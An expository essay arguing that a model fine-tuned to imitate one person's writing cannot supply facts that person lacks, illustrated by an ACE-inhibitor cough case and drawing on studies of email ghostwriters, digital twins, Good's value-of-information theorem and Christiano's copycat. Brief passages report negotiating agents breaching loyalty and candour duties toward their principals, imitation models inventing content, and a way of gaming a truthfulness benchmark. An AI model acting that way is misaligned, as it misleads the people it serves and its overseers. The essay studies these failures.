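# Why Imitating a User's Own Writing Cannot Capture What Would Actually Help Them

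## Two questions about a user: what would they say, and what would help them?

Personalizing a language model means fitting a general-purpose model to one person. One way to do this is to train the model further on that person's emails, notes and messages until its text closely resembles what they would have written. Predicting what a person would say is different from helping them, though people who build such systems usually hope that a model that does the first well will also do the second. The hope is natural, since a friend who can finish someone's sentences tends to know a good deal about what that person wants. A fairly ordinary medical case shows how prediction and help can differ.

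A woman has had a dry cough for two months and asks which antihistamine to buy. Her emails over that time blame allergies. They also mention her blood pressure tablets, which are an ACE inhibitor, but she has never connected them with the cough.

ACE inhibitors often cause this kind of cough. In *Adverse Effects of Angiotensin-Converting Enzyme Inhibitors in Humans*, Na Takuathung, Sakuludomkan and colleagues (2022) pooled placebo-controlled trials and found that the drugs multiplied the risk of a dry cough by about 2.7, or roughly one extra case for every 28 people treated. Ramipril is a typical ACE inhibitor. *Side effects of ramipril*, a patient page from Britain's NHS, says that cough medicines do not usually help with a cough caused by ramipril, and that anyone whose cough carries on should talk to a doctor because another medicine may be better. The substitute is usually an angiotensin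 receptor blocker, a different type of blood pressure drug, according to the NHS's *Common questions about ramipril*.

Her mistake is a plausible one. Gündogan-Yilmaz, Wahedi and colleagues (2026), in *Dose-dependent relationships in potential prescribing cascades*, examined dispensing records from more than 600 Dutch pharmacies and found 11,475 people who had started both an ACE inhibitor and an antihistamine within a year of each other. If the two drugs were unrelated, about half of these people should have started with each. Instead, 7,294 started with the ACE inhibitor and 4,181 with the antihistamine, and correcting for general prescribing trends removed only a little of the imbalance. Dispensing records do not show why people took a drug, or even whether these patients were coughing, so the study does not establish a cause. But the imbalance is what one would expect if some patients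 and their doctors were treating a side effect as an allergy.

The useful reply is to suggest that the woman ask her doctor whether the blood pressure medicine could be causing her cough. It is better to refer her to a doctor than to give a diagnosis, because she may have an allergy after all, and she should not stop taking the tablets on her own. Given the same question, a model of her writing produces text about which antihistamines make her drowsy and how bad the pollen has been, because that is what she would have written.

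### Prediction, fine-tuning and assistants

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. To write, it selects a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the step. In pre-training, the first phase of building a model, developers run it over a large collection of books, articles, code and web conversations. At each point they adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the token that actually came next becomes slightly more probable. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains that developers train models this way because accurate prediction requires many other abilities, which are more useful to them than completing documents. For example, a model cannot reliably continue a worked solution to 347 × 28 unless it can multiply.

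To predict text by or about people, a model similarly has to keep track of what each person believes. Marks and colleagues give the example of a short story, completed by a model straight out of pre-training, in which Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job, unaware that David has wanted the same job for months. The model has to write Linda as someone who doesn't know this, even though the story has just stated it. The same applies to the woman with the cough. A good prediction of her next email leaves out the side effect she doesn't know about, even if the pre-training data included many leaflets on ACE inhibitors.

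Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, more carefully chosen body of text. The procedure can be the same as in pre-training, with only the text changed. Fine-tuning on one person's own writing is *personal-text fine-tuning*, and it produces an *imitation model*, which outputs what that person would write or do in a given situation. Suppose the input ends with "this cough must be". A general model might spread its probability over a cold, the flu, asthma and other continuations. After fine-tuning on a few hundred of the woman's emails, the model puts most of the probability on the pollen. The fine-tuning has moved probability towards what she tends to write about her cough, without adding evidence about its cause.

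Developers turn such a model into an assistant, such as a chatbot, by formatting the input as a dialogue between a user and a character called the Assistant, and having the model complete the Assistant's side. This works to some extent without further training; Marks and colleagues mention an early version that placed fourteen sample conversations before the user's question. Post-training then adjusts the model's parameters to make helpful and accurate replies more likely and inaccurate or harmful ones less likely. Much of this training is *preference fine-tuning*, which uses people's choices between answers or ratings of them, rather than text those people wrote.

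An assistant therefore still predicts text, but it predicts a different speaker. *Persona selection model*, a shorter account for general readers from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes the user's request as filling the user's turn and the model as completing the Assistant's. An imitation model instead writes more of the user's turn. In the cough example, the imitation model continues the woman's email, while the assistant answers it from roughly the position of a pharmacist. Developers reward the assistant for being right about coughs, but being right lowers the imitation model's training error only where the woman would have been right too.

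### Ghostwriter, delegate, adviser

The word "personalization" covers at least three jobs, and each has its own idea of success.

A *ghostwriter* writes as the user. It succeeds when the text reads as the user would have written it, and researchers can measure this fairly directly by hiding something the user really wrote and comparing the draft with it. Nicolicioiu, Iofinova and colleagues (2024), in *Panza*, fine-tuned models on the emails of seven people. They scored each draft by the word sequences it shared with the email the person had actually sent, and used a separate measure of how closely the drafts as a whole matched the person's style. Human readers could also assign drafts to the right author. *Explicit Style Extraction for Personalized Long-Form Text Generation* (2026) also relies on overlap with the user's real text, and its method picks up habits as small as the way a reviewer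 signs off. These tests are sensible for a ghostwriter. By this standard, a draft that argues better than the user would, in words the user would never choose, is a worse draft, and many users would agree. Nicolicioiu and colleagues tested their models' general knowledge separately, with a standard set of benchmarks, rather than expecting overlap to measure it.

A *delegate* acts for the user, and the standard for success is less settled. In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to stand in for individuals in groups trying to reach a consensus. They count a representative as successful if the group's procedure yields an outcome equivalent to the one it would have yielded with the person taking part, even if the representative's wording differs from the person's. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude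 models traded belongings for the company's San Francisco employees over a week, to test whether the models could work out what people wanted and strike deals those people would be happy with. This is a different test, because someone may be delighted with a deal they would not have managed to get alone.

American agency law provides another standard, which *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) uses to test AI agents that bargain for someone. Under that law, an agent must act loyally for the benefit of the principal (the person it acts for), stay within its authority, keep confidences, and deal candidly and diligently. None of these duties concerns how closely the agent resembles the principal. The models' rates of faithful success ranged from 6% to 75%, and 48% of the agreements they reached breached a duty. Suppose the woman tells a delegate to buy something for her allergies. If the aim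 is an equivalent outcome, the delegate should order the tablets she would have ordered, but if the aim is loyalty and candour, a delegate that has the drug information should arguably warn her before spending her money.

An *adviser* addresses the user, and succeeds if the user ends up deciding better than they would have without the advice. An adviser doesn't need to resemble the user, but does need to know the user's circumstances. In *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalized conversation, the chatbot had standing instructions to help each user towards a clear outcome and to use only personal details relevant to the question. The instructions suggest that, for career advice, a recent mathematics degree matters more than being a practising Buddhist. This method, called *profile prompting*, puts facts about the user into the model's input and leaves its parameters unchanged. It treats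 those facts as evidence about the user's situation, not as patterns to reproduce. The blood pressure tablets show how much this can matter, because an adviser would recognize them as the clue, while a ghostwriter would treat them only as something the woman sometimes mentions.

*Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, makes a similar distinction between "user-substituting" agents, which take on the user's profile as their own role, and "user-adaptive" agents, which adjust themselves to serve a real user. Ghostwriters and delegates are user-substituting, while advisers are user-adaptive. However, the survey formally defines the goal of personalized agents as maximizing a reward that reflects the user's satisfaction or alignment, which leaves open whether a satisfied user was well served. The woman, for example, would be satisfied with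 a good antihistamine recommendation for at least the first week.

Others treat the two questions as one. *Guardian Angels* (Gwern, 2025) proposes a personal "digital twin", a model meant to stand in for a particular person. It claims that a model trained on someone's emails and chats "can predict what they would say, and write like them", and can therefore plan and evaluate on that person's behalf. The proposal depends heavily on this inference from predicting what someone would say to planning and evaluating for them.

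The same prediction can work well for ghostwriting and fail as advice. The woman is about to write to her sister that the pollen is dreadful, that loratadine has done nothing, and that she plans to try cetirizine. An imitation model generates almost the same message before she has typed it. As ghostwriting, this is close to perfect. As delegation, where the system orders the cetirizine for her, it passes if the standard is what she would have done. As advice, it fails because it repeats her mistaken theory when she needed to hear a possibility she had not considered. A sentence telling her to ask her doctor about the tablets would give her that, but it shares almost no wording with the message she was going to send, so it would count as an error in a test of imitation.

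### The strong thesis and the defensible one

A model that imitates its user can still help that user, despite the example of the cough. Someone who sends forty routine emails a day is better off with decent ghostwritten drafts. A delegate who merely copies the user's choices does well wherever the user already has the relevant facts, as people generally do about which afternoons they are free or what they like to eat. A model that imitated a competent pharmacist would also very likely mention the side effect when told about the same cough and tablets, because the pharmacist would. Imitation fails in the example because the model imitates the user, who is the one person who needs the information.

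Only a narrower claim is defensible, that an imitation's accuracy does not measure how much it helps, and that the two diverge when the user lacks information that would change the best decision. The *information gap* is the benefit a person loses in this way. For the woman, it is the difference between another month of coughing on antihistamines and a conversation that might end with a change of prescription. A more accurate model of her emails would not reduce this gap.

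This point needs defending because, although nobody would claim that a perfect copy of a patient makes a good doctor, the measures in use often presuppose something close to it. Gwern would judge a digital twin partly by how accurately it predicts its owner and how little the owner has to edit its drafts, and both measures reward a model for sharing the owner's errors. A stronger objection is that the gap between imitation and help exists but matters little. Good advice depends heavily on what a person values, can afford and will put up with, and a person's own writing is an excellent source for all of that. An adviser who didn't know about the woman's dread of drowsiness would also serve her badly. If most bad advice comes from misjudging the user, and only a little from sharing the user's ignorance, then imitation accuracy could be a serviceable guide to helpfulness in practice, and the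 defensible thesis would be true but not very important.

The defensible form of the claim is therefore the one to test, partly with empirical evidence. It would be in doubt if models that predicted their users better also gave them better advice in cases where those users were mistaken. Even if it were true, it would matter little if such cases were rare or did little harm.

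## How a model is fitted to one person's writing, and what that writing records

Personal-text fine-tuning starts with a collection of one person's writing, and for many people the largest collection is their sent email. Nicolicioiu and colleagues built their email writer, Panza, using seven mailboxes of between 166 and 742 emails each. Four had belonged to employees of Enron, the energy company whose business email an American regulator made public, and researchers donated the other three. The team held back a fifth of each mailbox for testing.

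Someone using an email-writing tool types a short instruction and expects an email back, so the model has to train on instructions paired with emails. A mailbox contains only the emails, so Nicolicioiu and colleagues had a general-purpose model invent the instructions. Given a real email, it wrote an instruction of at most three sentences that could have produced it. For example, one donor had turned down an invitation from Ernie in order to save time and energy for administrative work that semester. The model's instruction for this email was to write to Ernie "declining an invitation, citing a need to prioritize other administrative tasks". A second model, which can be another copy of the first, then trains to produce the real email from the instruction. Because the instruction already includes the decision to decline, the second model learns how this person declines invitations but very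 little about which ones he declines.

### The text-imitation loss

Training needs a number that says how far the model is from the real email. The standard one is the average negative log probability of the words the person actually wrote:

loss = −(1/T) × [log p(w₁) + log p(w₂) + … + log p(w_T)]

T is the number of words (strictly, tokens) in the real email. Each p(wₜ) is the probability the model gave to the person's actual word at position t, given the instruction and all the real words before it. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss. *MIRROR* (Lai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains that some personalization methods also weight each term of the loss, so that words thought to be typical of the user count for more.

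Suppose the woman with the cough wrote that it must be the pollen. A model that gave "pollen" a probability of 0.6 incurs a penalty of 0.51 at that word, while one that gave it only 0.05 and put most of its probability on her tablets incurs a penalty of 3.0. The second model's penalty is almost six times as large, even though that model may well be closer to the truth about her cough.

### Adapters and retrieval

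Full fine-tuning adjusts every parameter, which takes more than 60 gigabytes of graphics memory for a model with seven billion parameters. No ordinary home computer has that much. The usual alternative is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small correction to them. The weights of one layer might form a 4,096 by 4,096 grid of nearly 17 million numbers. LoRA builds the correction by multiplying a 4,096 by 16 grid by a 16 by 4,096 grid, so training has to set only about 131,000 numbers. Panza did better with RoSA, a variant that also adds scattered corrections to individual weights. RoSA performed about as well as full fine-tuning, ran on a 24-gigabyte graphics card and usually took less than an hour.

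Panza can also compare a request with the person's old emails and add the closest ones to the model's input. This retrieval helped a model that had no personal training. With a fine-tuned model, it made the drafts less like the emails the person actually sent, apparently because the model copied too much from old messages. Nicolicioiu and colleagues therefore also included retrieved emails during training, sometimes leaving them out, so that the model could learn to ignore irrelevant ones. This combination worked best overall.

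A model can also be fitted to a person without changing its weights. *Personality Latents* (2026) describes a method that learns a compact numerical code from each person's writing and feeds it to the model. The codes carried personality types into new text better than prompts did. However, personality accounted for only a small part of the differences between people's codes, so most of what the method picks up from someone's writing is something else.

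### What Panza's tests measured

Panza's imitations are convincing. The readers who matched drafts to authors chose correctly among four models about 85% of the time, against 25% for guessing. In a harder test, three evaluators judged emails that supposedly came from someone they knew. They found 3 of 15 genuine emails suspicious, compared with 6 of 15 from Panza and 11 of 15 from a model without personal training. Panza's result was the same whether it had trained on most of the mailbox or on only 75 emails. Nicolicioiu, Iofinova and colleagues later warned, in *Cheap and Effective Personalization of Foundation Language Models* (2025), that an attacker with a small sample of someone's writing could impersonate them cheaply.

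Fine-tuning also matched users' style better than showing a stronger model the whole mailbox. GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, received all of two users' training emails in its input and still scored below 0.01 on a measure of style that runs from 0 to 1, while Panza scored 0.96 and 0.93. Two outsiders who trained Panza on their own mail rated the usefulness of its drafts at about 2.5 on a three-point scale, against 2.16 for an untuned model with retrieval. Two people is a small sample, but they rated usefulness directly.

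In the most informative test here, Nicolicioiu and colleagues had each person's model write every other person's emails. The style score was high only when a model wrote as its own user, but the overlap in wording with the real email hardly depended on whose model wrote the draft. The instruction already contained the content, so any of the models could get it roughly right, and the personal training added the style.

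It did not always preserve the content, either. One instruction was to write an email saying that the sender would be in the office on Thursday afternoon and Friday. The model trained on the emails of Sara, one of the Enron employees, produced a brisk, believable message saying she would be out of the office on Friday.

### MIRROR and the case against copying word by word

Lai and colleagues at the Chinese technology company Baidu argue that the loss above produces shallow personalization. It treats only one word as correct at each position, so a different sentence that would have suited the user equally well counts as a mistake. The model is also trained to continue only from the user's own words. In real use, it must continue from its own output, which may already have drifted from the user's writing. Giving some words more weight solves neither problem.

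A model trained with an imitation method called NextQuill was asked for a headline about H&M's updated classics and wrote "Jenna Holmes' '90s Style Is Too Retro For A 2013 Cover (PHOTOS)". The real headline did end in "(PHOTOS)", so the model had learned the writer's habit, but it invented the rest. The same method produced a fluent research abstract that reported 11 blind participants, a number that appeared nowhere in the request.

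MIRROR runs the same model under two conditions. The "student" sees the user's past writing and the new request, and writes its own draft. The "teacher" sees all of this plus the text the user really wrote. It doesn't write anything. At each position in the student's draft, it gives its own probabilities for the next word, and training moves the student's probabilities towards them. The distance between the two sets of probabilities, P and Q, is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

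JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where M is the average of P and Q

KL is a standard measure of how badly one distribution approximates another. In one test, the real title of a paper began "Input-Output Realization", and MIRROR's began "Conversion of". Plain imitation would never have trained the model to continue from "Conversion of", since the author didn't write it. With MIRROR, a teacher given the real title can still guide the student from there towards the right technical terms. A second version, MIRROR-F, adds some plain imitation for names, numbers and technical terms that already appear in the request or the user's past writing.

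Lai and colleagues tested both versions, MIRROR and MIRROR-F, on research abstracts, news headlines and paper titles, using small models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. A larger model graded how well each output covered the content of the real text. On abstracts, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 0.695 before any personal training and 0.600 after plain imitation. MIRROR scored 0.704 and MIRROR-F 0.714, only slightly better than the model without personal training. Both versions also lost less ability than other trained methods on tasks outside the training, such as product reviews. On headlines, however, the 4-billion-parameter model without personal training beat both versions on content and style, and on paper titles it nearly tied with MIRROR-F.

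MIRROR learns from a text more sensibly than word-by-word copying does, and the objection to copying behind it seems right. But it adds nothing to what the text contains, because the teacher's only advantage over the student is access to what the user wrote. If the woman's email blames the pollen, that is the explanation the teacher gets from it.

### How closely digital twins match their people

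A model that writes like someone may still fail to predict what that person thinks about a new subject. Studies of digital twins test this by asking the person and the model the same questions and comparing their answers. Most of these twins use profile prompting rather than fine-tuning, and most of the profiles come from surveys or interviews rather than emails.

The best-known study is *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI interviewer spoke with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, and the participants also completed surveys, experiments and games played for money. In the current version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 reads this material and answers as the person would. The researchers removed the test questions and close equivalents from the material. The results below are for 150 questions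 from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes.

| Source of the prediction | Answers that matched the person's |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The sample's most common answer | 59.3% |
| Demographic details | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and surveys | 72.8% |
| Open model fine-tuned on other participants' data and answers | 75.2% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

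People don't answer a survey exactly the same way twice, so the last row is a sensible ceiling. Predicting answers from someone's age, race, politics and so on was barely better than giving everyone the most popular answer. The interview and surveys together closed about two thirds of the distance from there to the ceiling. This is good evidence for the defenders of imitation, because people's own accounts of themselves contain a great deal of specific information that a model can use. The benefit came more from what people said than from how they said it. When Park and colleagues replaced the transcripts with bullet-point summaries, accuracy fell only to 68.7%.

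The same material did not help predict what people did in five economic games with real money at stake. On a scale from 0 to 1, predictions from the interviews and surveys were off by 0.29 on average, compared with 0.27 for predictions from demographics and 0.28 for giving everyone the average choice. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may capture the values people express without showing how people act on those values when something is at stake.

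Headline accuracy figures in this field can mislead unless they are compared with random guessing. In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,058 Americans on 500 questions and built digital twins that were 71.72% accurate on questions held back from the model. When the participants answered again, they matched their own earlier answers 81.72% of the time. Taking that as the maximum possible accuracy, the twins achieved about 88% of it, while random guessing, which scored 59.17%, achieved 72%.

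### Accuracy about a group and accuracy about a person

If 60% of a town prefers tea to coffee, a model that predicts tea for everyone is right 60% of the time without having learned anything about any particular resident. Another model might reproduce the 60–40 split and still assign the preferences to the wrong people. That model could satisfy a market researcher who only needs the overall split, but not a resident who wants it to order their drink.

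Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, distinguished between the two kinds of success. They invited the Twin-2K-500 participants back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, on subjects from luxury shopping to hiring algorithms, and asked the twins the same questions. Accuracy measured how close a twin's answer was to the person's, so a 6 in place of a 5 on a seven-point scale scored 0.833. Twins given each person's answers to over 500 questions scored 0.748. Twins given only 14 demographic facts scored 0.746, and a model told nothing about the person scored 0.734.

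The detailed answers did help the twins to rank people. The correlation between twins and humans across participants, which measures how well the twins' answers predict who will score high and who will score low, rose from 0.145 with demographics alone to a still weak 0.197 with everything. Peng and colleagues explain how ranking can improve when accuracy does not. Two people of similar background might rate their lack of control over life at 2 and 4. Demographic twins might answer 3 for both, while detailed twins might answer 3 and 5, which puts the two people in the right order but is still one point out for each. The twins' answers also varied less than people's did in 154 of the 164 outcomes, and on average they were closer to the answers of the model given no personal information than to those of their own humans.

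The twins were more useful for describing groups, but still imprecise. Their average answer to a question was about as reliable as the average from ten real people. Predicting individuals well also doesn't guarantee an accurate picture of the group. Park and colleagues' twins predicted individuals much better, but they still understated how much people differ and overstated how strongly their attitudes correlate.

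Other studies report much higher correlations. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, built twins of 500 people from a long-running German household survey and tested the twins on 183 held-back questions. Their best results were an accuracy of 78.8% and a correlation of 0.590. Newer models may explain part of the difference from Peng and colleagues' results. Another likely reason is that the held-back questions came from the same survey as the profiles, so answers about work and family could help predict other answers on those topics. Peng and colleagues asked about new situations instead. A personal assistant would face both kinds of question, but its user is more likely to want help with new situations.

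*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) distinguishes a correlation across people on one question from a correlation across questions for one person. The second can be high even if the twin captures little that is specific to that person. Almost everyone agrees more strongly with "I try to be kind" than with "I enjoy hurting people", so a twin of a stranger would reproduce much of that pattern.

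Tests that start from people's own writing are rarer and less encouraging. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) used people's text to predict their personality questionnaire results, then compared these predictions with ones based on how people usually score. In many set-ups the models stayed close to the typical scores, which kept the average error low without capturing the individual. GPT-4 did better, but only on some traits. In *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained a model called Chiron on questionnaires, essays, blogs and online posts. It predicted individual behaviour with an accuracy of 0.504, against 0.393 to 0.418 for leading general models, so specialized training helps. But its estimates of people's psychological traits correlated at only 0.39 with those people's own reports.

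### What people leave out of their writing

A person who trains a model on their own notes can see fairly quickly what the notes contain. *Making of #IAN* is a first-hand account by a PhD student who fine-tuned GPT-J, an early open model, on about 50 megabytes of emails, chat messages and notes. The student found the model surprisingly useful for generating ideas, and also good at suggesting tattoos. When given the subject of political polarization, it linked the subject to a concept from the economist Tyler Cowen, a connection the student couldn't remember having made. The model did badly on factual questions. When asked for the capital of Spain, it produced a string of further questions, and when the student supplied the start of the answer instead, it gave Seville before Madrid.

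A current model would have no trouble with Madrid, but the result of the author's experiment with money is harder to attribute to the model's age. When asked to continue a ten-year investment plan, #IAN proposed more spending on research, travel and learning, more support for PhD students and a local sustainability network, and more involvement in effective altruism. The author thought these were worthy causes but had hoped for recommendations of index-tracking funds. The plan was probably a rather good record of what the author cared about, but someone who wants fund recommendations is unlikely to have written that in their notes.

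Writers also leave out what they and their readers take for granted. The woman's sister already knows that she has high blood pressure, so the woman never explains in an email when she started the tablets, although a doctor would ask about that first. An interviewer can fill such gaps by asking. Park and colleagues' interviewer asked participants to tell their life stories and asked whether they or anyone close to them had been arrested, which people don't put in messages to coworkers. Panza's prompt has room for users to type in their job, their address and the names of their boss and children.

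People also choose what to tell each audience. Six of the seven mailboxes used for Panza held mainly business email. A model trained on one of them learns how its owner writes to colleagues, and if the owner hides debts or an illness from them, more business emails won't reveal it. Given a sentence to complete about a deepest, darkest secret, #IAN wrote vague lines about growing old. Surveys have a related problem. Peng and colleagues found that twins matched their humans less well where people tend to give the answer that makes them look good.

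A mailbox shows how its owner dealt with the invitations that arrived, but it provides little evidence of how they would respond to choices they have never faced, such as a job abroad or a serious diagnosis. In such cases, the model's own tendencies can determine its answer. Toubia and colleagues asked about a vaccine with a 5% risk of death that would prevent a flu with a 10% risk of death. About 45% of the human participants refused it, but only 4% of their digital twins did.

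Things the person never learned are the hardest to detect. The woman's emails don't mention that ACE inhibitors can cause coughs, because she doesn't know it, or that water is wet, because that is too obvious to mention. The text doesn't show the difference, so a model may treat both as common knowledge. When Toubia and colleagues asked how many African countries belong to the United Nations, 98.8% of the twins gave the correct answer, 54, while the humans' guesses shifted with a number they had been shown beforehand. The twins failed to imitate the humans, though an adviser could use the extra knowledge.

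*Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) studies simulated users, which are models that play the human side of a conversation so that developers can test assistants. When the description of a user lacked something relevant, the simulator tended to rely on assumptions and behave like a generic user. The researchers improved the descriptions by noting where each simulated conversation differed from the real one. One round of corrections raised the average fidelity score from 3.4 to 4.9 out of 10, and ten rounds raised it to 6.1. In related tests, descriptions from a model trained on such corrections also helped with tasks it had not seen. But every correction relied on a record of what the person had actually done, which does not exist for a decision they have yet to make.

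## Why a model of the user leaves out what the user does not know

A thousand more emails from the woman with the cough would teach a model a good deal about her, but none of them would mention that her tablets can cause a cough. The argument that imitation has this limit in general, and not only in her case, rests on three premises:

1. A model trained to imitate someone reaches its lowest loss when it gives every possible reply the same probability that the person would.
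2. The probability that a person writes something does not depend on facts the person doesn't know.
3. The most helpful reply sometimes consists of such a fact.

If these are all true, a model can imitate someone perfectly and still leave out the reply that would help them most.

The premise about training follows from the loss itself. Let h(r) be the probability that the person gives reply r in some situation, and m(r) the model's probability for the same reply. The average loss over many such situations is

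−Σ h(r) log m(r) = H(h) + KL(h‖m)

H(h) measures how unpredictable the person is, which training cannot change. KL(h‖m) measures the mismatch between the model's probabilities and the person's. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise, even when the model's replies are wiser than the person's.

The premise about ignorance is easier to dispute, because unknown facts leave traces. If the tablets are causing the cough, antihistamines won't cure it. She will still be complaining about it in her emails in three weeks, and in two months she may mention a doctor's appointment. Her emails also contain evidence that she hasn't put together, such as the dryness of the cough and perhaps the month she started the tablets. A good model could pick up the pattern, since it would help predict that the complaints will go on. So the premise is false if it means that her writing carries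 no information about the cause. It is true in a narrower sense, because once the input includes everything she has noticed and believes so far, the real cause makes no further difference to the probability of her next email. A model that had worked out the cause would therefore not lower its loss by putting it into an email that she will write without mentioning it.

### What a fact is worth

The premise about help needs a measure of how much a missing fact matters. Decision theorists use the *value of information*, which is the expected value of the best choice someone could make after learning something, minus the expected value of the best choice they could make without it. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that this value is never negative if the information is free. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) recounts that Frank Ramsey had anticipated the result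 in an unpublished note, and Hosiasson in a 1931 article.

In the proof, a is an act, s is a possible state of the world, U(a, s) is how good the act turns out to be in that state, and e is one of the answers that the person might learn. The two expected values are

without the information: maxₐ Σₛ P(s) U(a, s)

with the information: Σₑ P(e) maxₐ Σₛ P(s|e) U(a, s)

In the first line the person picks one act for all states, and in the second they may pick a different act for each answer. Someone who has learned the answer can ignore it and act as they would have anyway, which gives the same expected value as before. If some answer makes another act better, they can switch to it, which raises the expected value.

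In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz calls the general conclusion clearly false and looks for the problem in the proof's assumptions. The proof assumes that the information is free in a broad sense, so that getting it takes no money or time and causes no worry. It also assumes that learning the information doesn't change how well the acts turn out, as it does when someone reads the ending of a detective novel before starting it. Finally, it assumes that the person revises their beliefs correctly and then chooses the best act. This last condition matters for medical advice, because if the woman learned about the side effect and threw her tablets away, she could easily end up worse off.

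Good's theorem also calculates the value of information from the person's own beliefs. If the woman is certain that she has an allergy, she believes no answer about the cause could change what she should do, so the information has no value by this measure. Measuring what she is missing requires knowing how often each cause actually occurs among people like her, instead of relying on her own beliefs.

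### The cough in invented numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that among people who have this cough and take these tablets, an allergy causes the cough in 70% of cases and the tablets cause it in 30%. The right remedy is an antihistamine if the cause is an allergy and a new prescription if it is the tablets. The right remedy is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. People can't tell which cause they have, and in either case they choose antihistamines 90% of the time and ask for a new prescription 10% of the time.

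| Way of choosing | Expected value |
|---|---|
| A perfect copy of these people | 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66 |
| The best choice without knowing the cause (always antihistamines) | 0.70 |
| The best choice when the cause is known | 1.00 |

The perfect copy falls 0.34 short of the informed choice. The information gap accounts for 0.30 of this, and inconsistency accounts for the other 0.04. People who cannot tell the cases apart do best by always assuming the more likely one, but these people sometimes don't. A model that always gave their most common answer would recover the 0.04 but none of the 0.30, and it would imitate them less faithfully.

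To learn the cause, the woman would have to see a doctor and perhaps take a different drug for some weeks to see whether the cough stops. If we subtract 0.05 for that trouble, the informed choice is worth 0.95, which is still 0.25 more than the best uninformed choice.

When the medicine really is to blame, the perfect copy still gives the antihistamine reply a probability of 0.9 and the reply about her prescription 0.1. A more helpful model reverses these probabilities. The woman writes about antihistamines nine times out of ten. Each time she does, the copy has a loss of −ln 0.9, or 0.11 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms), and the helpful model has a loss of −ln 0.1, or 2.30 nats. Over everything she might write, the copy's loss averages 0.33 nats and the helpful model's averages 2.08. Training on her emails would therefore turn the helpful model into the copy, even if the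 helpful model were right about the cause of every cough.

More of her writing only makes the copy more exact. With 100 such choices on record, an estimate of her 90% rate of choosing antihistamines would typically be off by about 3 percentage points, and with 10,000 choices by about 0.3 points. But the expected value of following the copy settles at 0.66. A copy that overestimated this rate at 95% would do better, with an expected value of 0.68.

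### The copycat and the blocks

Arbital's *Against mimicry*, an essay from the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano's blog on AI control, starts from a different weakness of imitation. It considers a "copycat", a system that predicts how its user would act and then acts the same way. Christiano thinks this design is more sensible than it first appears. Although the user is never in the machine's situation, they could operate the machine by remote control, and the copycat could predict what they would do with the controls. For tasks that humans are bad at, Christiano suggests that the copycat could imitate a human who has another AI system to help with the difficult parts.

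The attraction of imitating the user is safety. A copycat "never does anything you wouldn't do", so it will not try to take over the world unless its user would in its place. This guarantee is unusually easy to understand, and it also covers everyday advice. A faithful copy of the woman will not tell her to stop taking her blood pressure tablets, because she would never write that, but for the same reason it will not suggest that she ask her doctor about them.

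Christiano argues that a machine usually cannot copy a person exactly because the two have different abilities. Suppose a human is training a robot to stack blocks. The human succeeds in 95% of trials, taking about 3 seconds, and knocks the pile over in the other 5%. The robot can also stack the blocks, but it needs 10 seconds. It can knock the pile over almost exactly as the human does. If the goal is to resemble the human, the best robot is one that knocks the pile over every time, because the human sometimes does that but never stacks the blocks so slowly.

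This result holds whether closeness means how often the robot and the human do the same thing or how hard it is to tell them apart. It also holds for the loss used to train language models. The trainer wants slow, successful stacking, but the human's record contains none, so the loss falls as a model moves probability from slow stacking to collapsing.

A better mimic than this robot might stack the blocks in 3 seconds, but with writing, some of what a person does will always be much easier to copy than the rest. The NextQuill model learned the easy part, a headline writer's "(PHOTOS)", but made up the story in front of it. A model of the woman might similarly learn to reproduce her complaints about pollen well before it could match her judgement about which of her relatives to ask for help.

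So a perfect copy would avoid some of the problems of an imperfect one, but the information gap would remain. Christiano's fallback is to have the system maximize something instead of copying directly, such as the quality of the outcome or a rater's score for how well an action reproduces the intended behaviour. He considers this sensible but not ideal, because maximization has its own dangers, which are what made copying attractive.

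### Falsehoods learned from the web

Language models once had a similar problem on a larger scale, with the web in place of the individual user. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) introduced a benchmark to detect *imitative falsehoods*, which are errors that models learn from text in which people make them. If most pages that discuss a myth repeat it, repeating the myth is the better prediction. Large models of the time, such as GPT-3, did worse than smaller ones because they were better at modelling the mistakes. Lin and colleagues suggested that fine-tuning models with an objective other than imitating web text was a more promising way to make them truthful than making them bigger.

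The pattern has since disappeared. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, an early 2025 update from the benchmark's creators, found that the most capable models were now often the most truthful, and that the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was probably close to human performance. Scores on the original multiple-choice version need some caution, because *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could in theory reach 79.6% on it without seeing the questions. The creators responded with a version that offers two carefully matched answers. Models' scores on the two versions were highly correlated, which suggests that few models had been exploiting the flaw.

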